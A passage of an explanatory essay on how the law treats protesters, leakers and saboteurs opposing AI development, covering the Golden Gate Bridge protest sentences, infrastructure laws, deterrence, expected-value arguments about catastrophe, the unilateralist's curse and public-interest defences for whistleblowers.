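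District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged 26 people, and seven of them went to trial in 2026. The jury began deliberating on 5 June and gave its verdict on 2 July. It convicted each defendant of six misdemeanours: four counts of false imprisonment, one of obstructing a thoroughfare and one of unlawful assembly, according to American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’* (2026). It also convicted Sara Cantor, who had dealt with the police for the group, of refusing to disperse, another misdemeanour.

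Mission Local (2026) reports that the jurors deadlocked on conspiracy, the only felony, with ten voting to convict and two to acquit. On a misdemeanour charge of trespassing to interfere with a business, eleven voted to acquit. Another San Francisco jury had convicted Kaufmyn on a similar charge a few weeks earlier. The outcomes may have differed because one protest was on a public bridge and the other was at a company's front door.

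On 21 August Judge Teresa Caffese sentenced each of the seven protesters to 30 days in jail, half of which they could serve in a work programme, and six months' probation. She also ordered each to pay more than $1,000. The convictions carried up to about five years. Reuters' *Pro-Palestinian protesters sentenced over blocking Golden Gate Bridge in 2024* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Throughout history, civil disobedience has mostly involved accepting legal consequences." She added that the protesters deserved respectful treatment, so her approach was close to Hoffmann's.

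Prosecutors dropped the charges on which the jury had deadlocked. The defendants remained free while they appealed, and their lawyers objected to any jail time. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence* quotes one lawyer asking why the court had refused the home detention it gives other people convicted of misdemeanours.

### How the charge can decide the sentence

Jenkins's charges and the jury's verdict limited how far Judge Caffese could take the protesters' motives into account. If two more jurors had voted to convict, the defendants would have had a felony conviction for the same four-hour protest on the bridge and faced a maximum of about 14 years. California judges can reduce some felonies to misdemeanours, but a protester can't count on that.

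A conspiracy charge is especially useful to prosecutors because California lets them charge an agreement to commit even a misdemeanour as a felony. Most protests involve such an agreement, and careful planning makes it easier to prove. The prosecutor, Angela Roze, used the group's meeting the night before as evidence. She also told jurors that the protesters' motive may have been to stop a genocide but that their intent was to stop traffic. The law usually draws this distinction, which leaves motive little role before sentencing.

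Prosecutors can also file many charges over a single protest. Jenkins publicly asked drivers stuck on the bridge to come forward, and her office filed 1,144 charges against the 26 protesters, an average of 44 each. By the end of the trial, 57 remained. Defence lawyers said nobody had brought felony charges over earlier blockades of the bridge. Jenkins said her concern was public safety.

Prosecutors can also be lenient. They offered most of the other 19 diversion, under which the protesters paid fines or did community service and avoided a conviction. This is much closer to the philosophers' idea of a penalty than anything the judge gave the seven.

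The case of the Stansted 15, who surrounded a deportation flight at an English airport in 2017, shows that protesters can face charges far more serious than their conduct warrants. Prosecutors first charged them with aggravated trespass, then with an aviation security offence that carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. None of them received an immediate prison sentence, because the judge accepted that their motives were humanitarian. Their convictions stood until 2021, when the Court of Appeal quashed them because the offence was meant for people who endanger airports and didn't fit the protesters' conduct.

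The charge may also determine whether a court considers a protester's rights before convicting her. In England, a person charged with obstructing a highway can argue that a conviction would be disproportionate. Ní Chearnaigh explains that if prosecutors charge her with aggravated trespass or interfering with key national infrastructure, the court will not separately consider whether a conviction would be disproportionate. A sympathetic judge can then help her only at sentencing.

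### Critical infrastructure and data centres

Section 7 of Britain's Public Order Act 2023 makes it an offence to interfere with the use or operation of key national infrastructure, with a maximum of 12 months in prison. Parliament's list covered transport, oil, gas, electricity generation and newspaper printing, but not data centres. The government designated data centres as "critical national infrastructure" in September 2024, but that is a policy for protecting them against threats such as cyberattacks and power cuts, and it does not add them to the Act's list. Ministers can add them by regulation, without a new Act.

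Oklahoma passed an influential law against trespassing on listed sites in 2017, after protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Trespass on these sites is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony with up to a year in prison if the trespasser intends to impede operations. Deliberate damage can bring ten years. More than a dozen US states have since passed similar laws. Oklahoma's original list included power stations, substations and telephone switching offices but did not name data centres. Other states' lists differ, so the same sit-in might be a minor trespass in one state and a felony in another.

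A protester could also come under these laws without entering the data hall. Large data centres often have their own substations, and some have gas turbines. Either may qualify as an energy facility. Under federal law, anyone who deliberately does more than $100,000 of damage to an energy facility faces up to 20 years in prison. Jessica Reznicek received eight years in 2021 for conspiring to damage the Dakota Access pipeline. A terrorism provision raised her recommended range from about three or four years to more than 17. An appeals court upheld the sentence because the trial judge said it would have been the same without that provision.

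There is good reason to punish people more severely for cutting off a hospital's electricity than for blocking a shop. A data centre may support a hospital, or it may only train models. A law that imposed the heavier penalty at every data centre would treat both kinds alike. It would also make it a serious crime to obstruct model training, which is what opponents of AI most want to protest against. A better law would require proof that the offender endangered an essential service.

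### Whether severe sentences deter

One argument for deterrence is that it protects people who have no part in the dispute. Drivers on the Golden Gate Bridge missed medical appointments, and a fire officer who visited the tunnels near the oil terminal thought nobody inside would survive a collapse. Another is that some protesters reoffend. Roger Hallam already had eleven relevant convictions at the time of the motorway conspiracy in 2022. Mark Goldfeder of the National Jewish Advocacy Center argued about the bridge protesters that a group that can predict a small fine may budget for it. He put the total cost at about $2,300 each, according to JNS's *Legal expert slams ‘leniency’ of 30-day sentence for anti-Israel protesters*.

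Jenkins hoped that jail would discourage other blockades, but the evidence that longer terms do so is weak. Just Stop Oil held its last action on 26 April 2025, seven weeks after the *Hallam* judgment. Prison may have been a reason, but the group says it had won its original demand, and Britain had by then changed its government and its policy on new oil and gas licences.

The *Hallam* judges noted that shorter sentences in earlier cases had not deterred the people before them, but people who were deterred don't appear in court. The judgment also contains some evidence that arrest and prosecution can be enough to deter people. Anna Holland, who threw the soup, and Chris Bennett, who occupied a tunnel, had each gone about two years without another offence before a judge sent them to prison. General research on crime, including a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, finds that the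 certainty of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Protesters who wait for the police are already certain to get caught, so some of them must have accepted the consequences in advance.

Severe sentences may also frighten people away from lawful protest. In its *R v Trowland summary* (2023), the Court of Appeal replied that deterrence differs from a "chilling effect", and that the bridge closure was nothing like an ordinary demonstration. The distinction is sound for someone who knows exactly what the law forbids, but someone who might face a conspiracy charge for attending a planning meeting could reasonably stay at home. Ní Chearnaigh cites a count by the campaign group Global Witness of about 7,000 arrests of climate activists in Britain since 2019, but arrests don't show how many people stayed away from protests.

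Long terms can also remove a reason to remain non-violent. Hallam was originally sentenced to five years for organising a non-violent blockade, the same as two of the Palestine Action defendants received for smashing up a factory. Even after his appeal, his term was only a year shorter than theirs, although they will probably serve a larger share of their terms. His long record partly explains why the sentences were so close. No study establishes that activists compare sentences and switch to sabotage. Most people who would block a road would never attack a factory, but a few might. If a protester faces similar terms for chaining a data centre's gate and for destroying its cooling system, the law gives her little reason to choose the less destructive act.

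## Whether catastrophic risk should change the legal response

English judges based the motorway protesters' prison sentences partly on the number of vehicles affected and the hours of delay. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone would say extinction matters more than any traffic jam. The same reasoning seems to excuse a leak, a blockade or the destruction of a training run.

### The argument from stakes

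In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could cause vast and irreversible harm.
2. Legal remedies would come too late to prevent it.
3. The act in question makes the harm less likely.
4. The law should therefore protect the person who does it.

The number of lives at stake makes the case for leniency look persuasive. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, an act that lowers its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Few judges would want to jail someone whose sit-in had saved that many people.

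But the calculation multiplies the size of the harm by the change in its probability, and that probability may stay the same or rise. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Act | Risk without it | Risk with it | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that leads a regulator to require a safeguard | 10% | 9.99% | 800,000 |
| Report with the same effect when the risk is lower | 1% | 0.99% | 800,000 |
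| Blockade of a closed office | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Sabotage that lets a less careful rival take the lead | 10% | 10.01% | −800,000 |

The two reports save the same number of lives, although one risk is ten times the other. A higher risk can still matter, because there is more of it to remove. Counting future generations would make the harm much larger, but the blockade would still save nobody and the sabotage would do even more damage. Someone who defends her act only by pointing to the stakes has shown that any effect it has would matter enormously, but not that the effect would be good.

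A tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe isn't enough to justify obstructing an AI deployment unless someone can rule out an equally tiny chance of making things worse. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is equivalent to 8,000 lives saved on average, but nobody can measure so small an effect on the future of an industry, so those lives could as easily be lost as saved.

### What a court could decide

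The first premise describes something that could plausibly happen, but experts disagree about how likely it is. According to Bommasani and colleagues, they also disagree about whether anyone can build AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A trial can't settle the disagreement over how likely AI is to cause human extinction. An actuary can use records of past fires to tell a judge how often houses burn down, but there is no such record for human extinction. If a verdict depended on that probability, jurors would have to rely on their own attitudes toward AI, and the outcome could depend on who was on the jury. Those attitudes vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

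With expert help, a court could decide narrower questions, such as whether a model gave correct instructions for growing a pathogen, whether managers had seen the result, and when they planned to release the model. It could also decide whether someone with the defendant's training could reasonably have thought the release dangerous, and whether her act could have affected the release. The law should therefore make protection depend on evidence about a particular danger, and leave the overall probability of catastrophe to legislators, whom voters can remove for judging it badly.

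### Whether the law is too slow and the act helps

The second premise is sometimes true. A company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, while a regulator may take weeks to read a complaint. But judges can issue emergency orders within hours when someone brings them the evidence. The premise is much more plausible for a release that is days away than for a protest campaign that lasts for years.

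Even where the law is too slow, a legislature could make it faster by giving an official the power to pause a release at short notice. That would help every employee with evidence, including those who would never break the law. The case for letting individuals act alone is stronger if the government has refused to create this power or the official who holds it ignores the evidence.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. A company may be able to restore a sabotaged training run from a backup. It may respond to a leak by letting fewer employees see test results, which would make the next danger harder to discover. But the leak may also start an investigation that prevents a disaster. An employee who reports to a regulator can't be sure of the effects either, but she does little damage if she is wrong.

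Even if all three premises are true of one act, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a law has to cover a kind of act, not just a single case. A law that protected engineers who prevent catastrophes by sabotage would also encourage engineers who wrongly believe they are preventing one, so legislators have to consider the results of all the sabotage the law would encourage.

### Other causes that claim catastrophe

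Many other people believe the harm they want to prevent is far more serious than trespassing. Climate activists and opponents of nuclear weapons fear mass death in the future, and some opponents of abortion believe mass death is happening now. Some supporters of AI think slowing it down will cause millions of deaths by delaying medical research.

A legislature can reasonably give special protection to reports about one subject, as federal law already does for nuclear and airline workers who report safety problems. This isn't unfair to people with other concerns, because a report doesn't obstruct anyone and the legislature can add other industries later. Favouring one subject is much harder to justify when excusing protesters who break the law. If only opponents of AI could use catastrophic risk as a defence, the state would be letting them block doors while prosecuting rival movements for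 the same thing.

A neutral rule could excuse anyone who had strong evidence that a particular activity was about to cause mass death and whose act was likely to prevent it. It would cover an engineer at a chemical plant as well as an AI researcher whose evidence was a failed weapons test. A general fear of AI or climate change would not qualify. The rule's effects would not be neutral, since slow harms with many causes would rarely qualify, however large. But a judge could apply it without deciding which movement is right. Lefkowitz's right to civil disobedience covers any reasonable cause, but it protects protesters only from condemnation, and only if they don't coerce anyone.

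### Why the stakes don't justify violence

If saving an expected 8,000 lives excuses a blockade, the same reasoning seems to excuse killing an executive. The document described in the federal complaint over the attack on Sam Altman's home seems to extend the reasoning to killing.

One answer is that violence probably wouldn't reduce the risk. A company that loses its chief executive still has its staff, computers and models. The successor might be less cautious, and officials might stop listening to peaceful critics. But this answer is fragile, because a determined enough person can convince herself that her attack would be the exception.

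A firmer answer is that people have a right not to be killed, and expecting a killing to do more good than harm isn't enough to override it. English judges took this view in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), when they convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy, whom they ate to save themselves and a companion from starving. If imminent starvation couldn't justify that killing, a disputed forecast about a future AI model can't justify one either.

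The law allows force against an attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher John Morreall, who thought that assaulting a slave owner chasing a runaway could be justified civil disobedience. In that example, the victim is known, the owner is about to seize him, and the assault may prevent it. An engineer who trains a model isn't attacking anyone in that sense, and any catastrophe would depend on many later decisions by other people. If a man were about to release a virus, anyone could use reasonable force to stop him, whether or not an AI had helped him design it, so the law doesn't need a special exception for AI.

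Some philosophers think that even the right not to be killed can be overridden if enough lives are at stake. They can still reject violence over AI, because nobody is close to certain that a particular killing would prevent a catastrophe. The prohibition on such violence should be absolute in practice, since the person most confident that she has found an exception may be the most mistaken. Punishment may not deter someone who expects everyone to be dead before her sentence ends, which is another reason to give frightened people a lawful channel that they believe will work.

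### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can cause harm even if none of them is violent or unusually reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone, such as by publishing a secret. Each member wants to act only if it would benefit everyone, but estimates that benefit with some random error.

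Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each of n people independently has a probability p of mistakenly thinking otherwise and publishing. The probability that they all refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The same thing happens in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and pay too much. Even when the group's average estimate is quite accurate, the most optimistic member determines the outcome. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each person would mistakenly act about 16% of the time, so with four people the chance that at least one acts is about half.

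For a laboratory of 1,000 people, the results are:

| Each person's chance of acting by mistake | Average number who act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 99.996% |

Even if every employee had a 99.9% chance of making the right decision, someone would probably make the wrong one. To keep the laboratory's risk of a wrong decision below 5%, each person's chance of error would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

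The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Colleagues talk and read the same test results, so they will often be right or wrong together, which usually makes a mistaken act by at least one of them less likely. Many employees also lack the access needed to leak the weights. If only 50 of the 1,000 could copy them, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error each would give a total risk of about 5%. Restricting access reduces mistaken leaks, but it also leaves fewer people able to discover a real danger.

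Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and didn't, but their restraint made no difference once his had bred. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

### Reports, leaks and sabotage

The unilateralist's curse is most serious when one person can decide the outcome and nobody can reverse it. If one employee publishes a model's weights, they are public even if 999 colleagues kept them secret. Sabotage creates the same problem in reverse, because one person can stop something that would have been good. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a veto in the UN Security Council. An engineer who can corrupt a training run has such a veto, even if everyone else in the laboratory rightly thinks the model is safe. A backup may limit the damage to lost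 time and money, but rival saboteurs could keep undoing one another's work.

A mistaken report to a regulator is far less dangerous. If each of the 1,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending one, the regulator still has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. But if it acts on only one in 20 mistaken reports, the chance that it wrongly pauses the model is about 5%, and it can lift the pause when it discovers the mistake. The regulator can also ask the other employees what they know. Bostrom and colleagues likewise recommend that people share their information before anyone acts, and that those who still disagree "comply in action, defy in thought".

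Giving a reporter an internal memo falls between these cases. The leak can't be undone, but the public and its officials still decide what to do about the model. If the employee was wrong, the leak may unfairly harm the company without causing any deaths.

Deferring to the employer doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse, though, because companies can also act unilaterally. If five developers could each release a dangerous model, its release may depend on the one that most underestimates the danger. An employee who alerts a regulator takes the decision away from the most optimistic company. The curse is therefore an argument for protecting her report as well as against sabotage.

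As another remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a majority vote among everyone able to take the step. They admit this group may be unrepresentative. In an AI laboratory it probably would be, since people who think frontier models are too dangerous to build may refuse to work there, and those who do work there often own equity.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may favour people who defied the majority, and a blog post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws on this admission. But they also argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg. They add that if other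 pressures make people too reluctant to act alone, the curse may bring independent action closer to the right level.

That last point applies well to whistleblowers. Fear of dismissal keeps many employees quiet, so protecting reports may correct an existing bias towards silence. It is a weaker argument for sabotage, where a single mistake can do much more harm.

People can also allow for the unilateralist's curse themselves. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another online reply, disputes that the curse is a problem for everyone, regardless of how rational they are. An engineer who is about to act alone should ask why none of her colleagues has acted. If they haven't seen the test result or are afraid of losing their jobs, she can infer little from their silence. If they have studied the result and think she has misread it, she has a good reason to show it to an independent expert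 before doing anything else.

### A public-interest defence for leakers

A public-interest defence would let a person charged with revealing a secret argue that the public was better off knowing it. Section 15 of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (2019) provides one for people permanently bound to secrecy, such as intelligence officers.

The defendant must first show that she acted to reveal an offence that she reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the government. The court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. It considers how serious the offence was, how much harm the disclosure risked, whether she revealed more than necessary, and whether the situation was urgent. Normally she must already have told her department's head, or a senior justice official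 if that was impractical. If nobody answered within a reasonable time, she must also have told the agency that reviews national security work and waited a reasonable time for its reply.

These reporting steps don't apply if the disclosure was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm. A grave danger therefore excuses the defendant from the steps, but doesn't expand what she may reveal. Suppose a Canadian intelligence officer learns that a private company is about to release a model that can help people make a nerve agent. If no one acting for the government is committing an offence, she has no defence under section 15 for disclosing this, even if thousands of people might die.

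Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that this was compatible with freedom of expression, because an intelligence officer could take his concerns to other officials, or ask for permission to publish and challenge a refusal in court. In *Official Secrecy and the Criminalisation of Unauthorised Disclosures*, Butler doubts that judges would reach the same decision today.

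The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, had also been sceptical. In 2017 it provisionally thought that the difficulties caused by a defence would outweigh its benefits. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Any reform to the law on official secrets must provide robust protection* (2017) rejected that view. The Law Commission later changed its mind, and its *Protection of official data* project ended in September 2020 with a recommendation for a defence open to officials, journalists and other members of the public.

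The defendant would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that both the recipient's having the information and the manner of disclosure were in the public interest. To illustrate the second requirement, the Law Commission gives the example of someone who releases thousands of irrelevant documents along with the important one. Similarly, a government scientist who told a reporter that a model had failed a weapons test would have a better case than one who published the model's answers.

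However, the disclosure would actually have to be in the public interest, so a scientist who reasonably misread an ambiguous test might have no defence, even if she couldn't have discovered her mistake before the release. A test of reasonable belief would be fairer, provided she had first approached any official who could have acted in time. The Law Commission left Parliament to define "public interest", so its proposal doesn't settle how much weight a catastrophic risk should carry.

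The UK government declined to change the 1989 Act. In its response, set out in *Legislation to counter state threats*, it preferred to improve the authorised routes for raising concerns. In March 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis said that security staff could have their concerns investigated through existing channels, without unauthorised publication, and that the government was not considering reform, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026).

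That is a good objection if the authorised routes work. The Law Commission also wanted to strengthen them, with an independent commissioner who could investigate quickly and compel people to cooperate. For most AI dangers, a commissioner would be more useful than a defence, because she could see evidence the whistleblower lacked, and the whistleblower wouldn't risk going to prison if a jury disagreed with them. A defence would still matter in the rare case where the commissioner failed to act. It would have to cover more than one statute, because 90 new disclosure offences were created after 1989, according to a count Butler cites. Neither a commissioner nor a defence would stop a private company from suing an employee.

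### Vindication after the fact

Another proposal is to convict the leaker or saboteur now but pardon her or shorten her sentence if events prove her right. The court then doesn't have to predict the future, and it seems unjust to keep someone in prison for a warning that came true.

The objection to pardoning leakers whose warnings come true is that it rewards luck. Suppose ten engineers at ten companies each leak files unlawfully because equally good evidence suggests a 10% chance that their company's model will cause a disaster. On average, one of the ten models will cause one. If the government pardons the engineer who leaked files about that model and leaves the other nine in prison, it treats them differently even though they did the same thing for the same reasons. An eleventh engineer who leaked on a hunch could also win a pardon if her guess was right.

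Judging leakers by results also favours those who fail to prevent a disaster. If a company withdraws its model because of a leak, the disaster never happens and the leaker appears to have raised a false alarm. If everyone ignores her and people die, she is vindicated, unless the disaster is extinction and nobody is left to pardon her.

A defender of the proposal could answer that criminal law already lets luck affect punishment. A drunk driver who kills a child receives a much longer sentence than one who gets home safely. Freeing one lucky engineer also doesn't make the other nine worse off. But the possibility of a pardon is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to act. It is most attractive to those who are most certain they are right, and the unilateralist's curse gives a reason to distrust their certainty.

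It would be better to reconsider a sentence when new evidence shows what the person had good reason to believe at the time. Suppose documents from a later lawsuit show that the company's own testers agreed with her and that managers hid their report. That should count in her favour whether or not the model ever hurt anyone. Clemency also doesn't require proof that the person was right. In 2017 President Obama shortened Chelsea Manning's 35-year sentence because he thought it disproportionate to those of other leakers, without claiming that she had been right to leak.

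### Wider protection for graver dangers

A legislature could instead protect more reports when the possible harm is greater. An employee might have to show that a factory accident was likely, but only that a pandemic was a serious possibility. Judges use similar reasoning in negligence cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. By that measure, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is as serious as a 50% chance of 200, since both mean 100 deaths on average.

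Some laws already treat reports of more serious dangers differently. SB 53 protects certain reports of lawful dangers only if the danger exceeds its threshold for catastrophic risk, and British law lets workers bypass the usual steps when they report exceptionally serious failures. But a threshold should add to ordinary protection rather than replace it, so that an employee who knows a product will probably kill 40 people doesn't have to exaggerate the number to keep her job.

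A sliding scale would let the risk of extinction outweigh everything else. Multiplying 8 billion deaths by almost any probability gives a large number, so a court that considered only expected deaths would have to protect every warning of extinction, however weak the evidence. Employees and their lawyers would soon learn to describe ordinary safety problems as threats to humanity.

The law can avoid this by letting an employee show a lower likelihood of harm when the harm would be more severe, while always requiring specific evidence. She would need to identify, for example, a particular model, a failed test or a missing safeguard. If she did, the law could protect her whatever her job, let her go straight to any competent official, and ensure she kept receiving her salary until a court had heard her claim. It would not let her publish weapons instructions, because they could do more harm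 when the danger is graver.

Wider protection would also bring more false alarms. If an office can properly investigate 200 warnings a year, receiving 2,000 helps only if its staff can quickly recognise the ones that matter.
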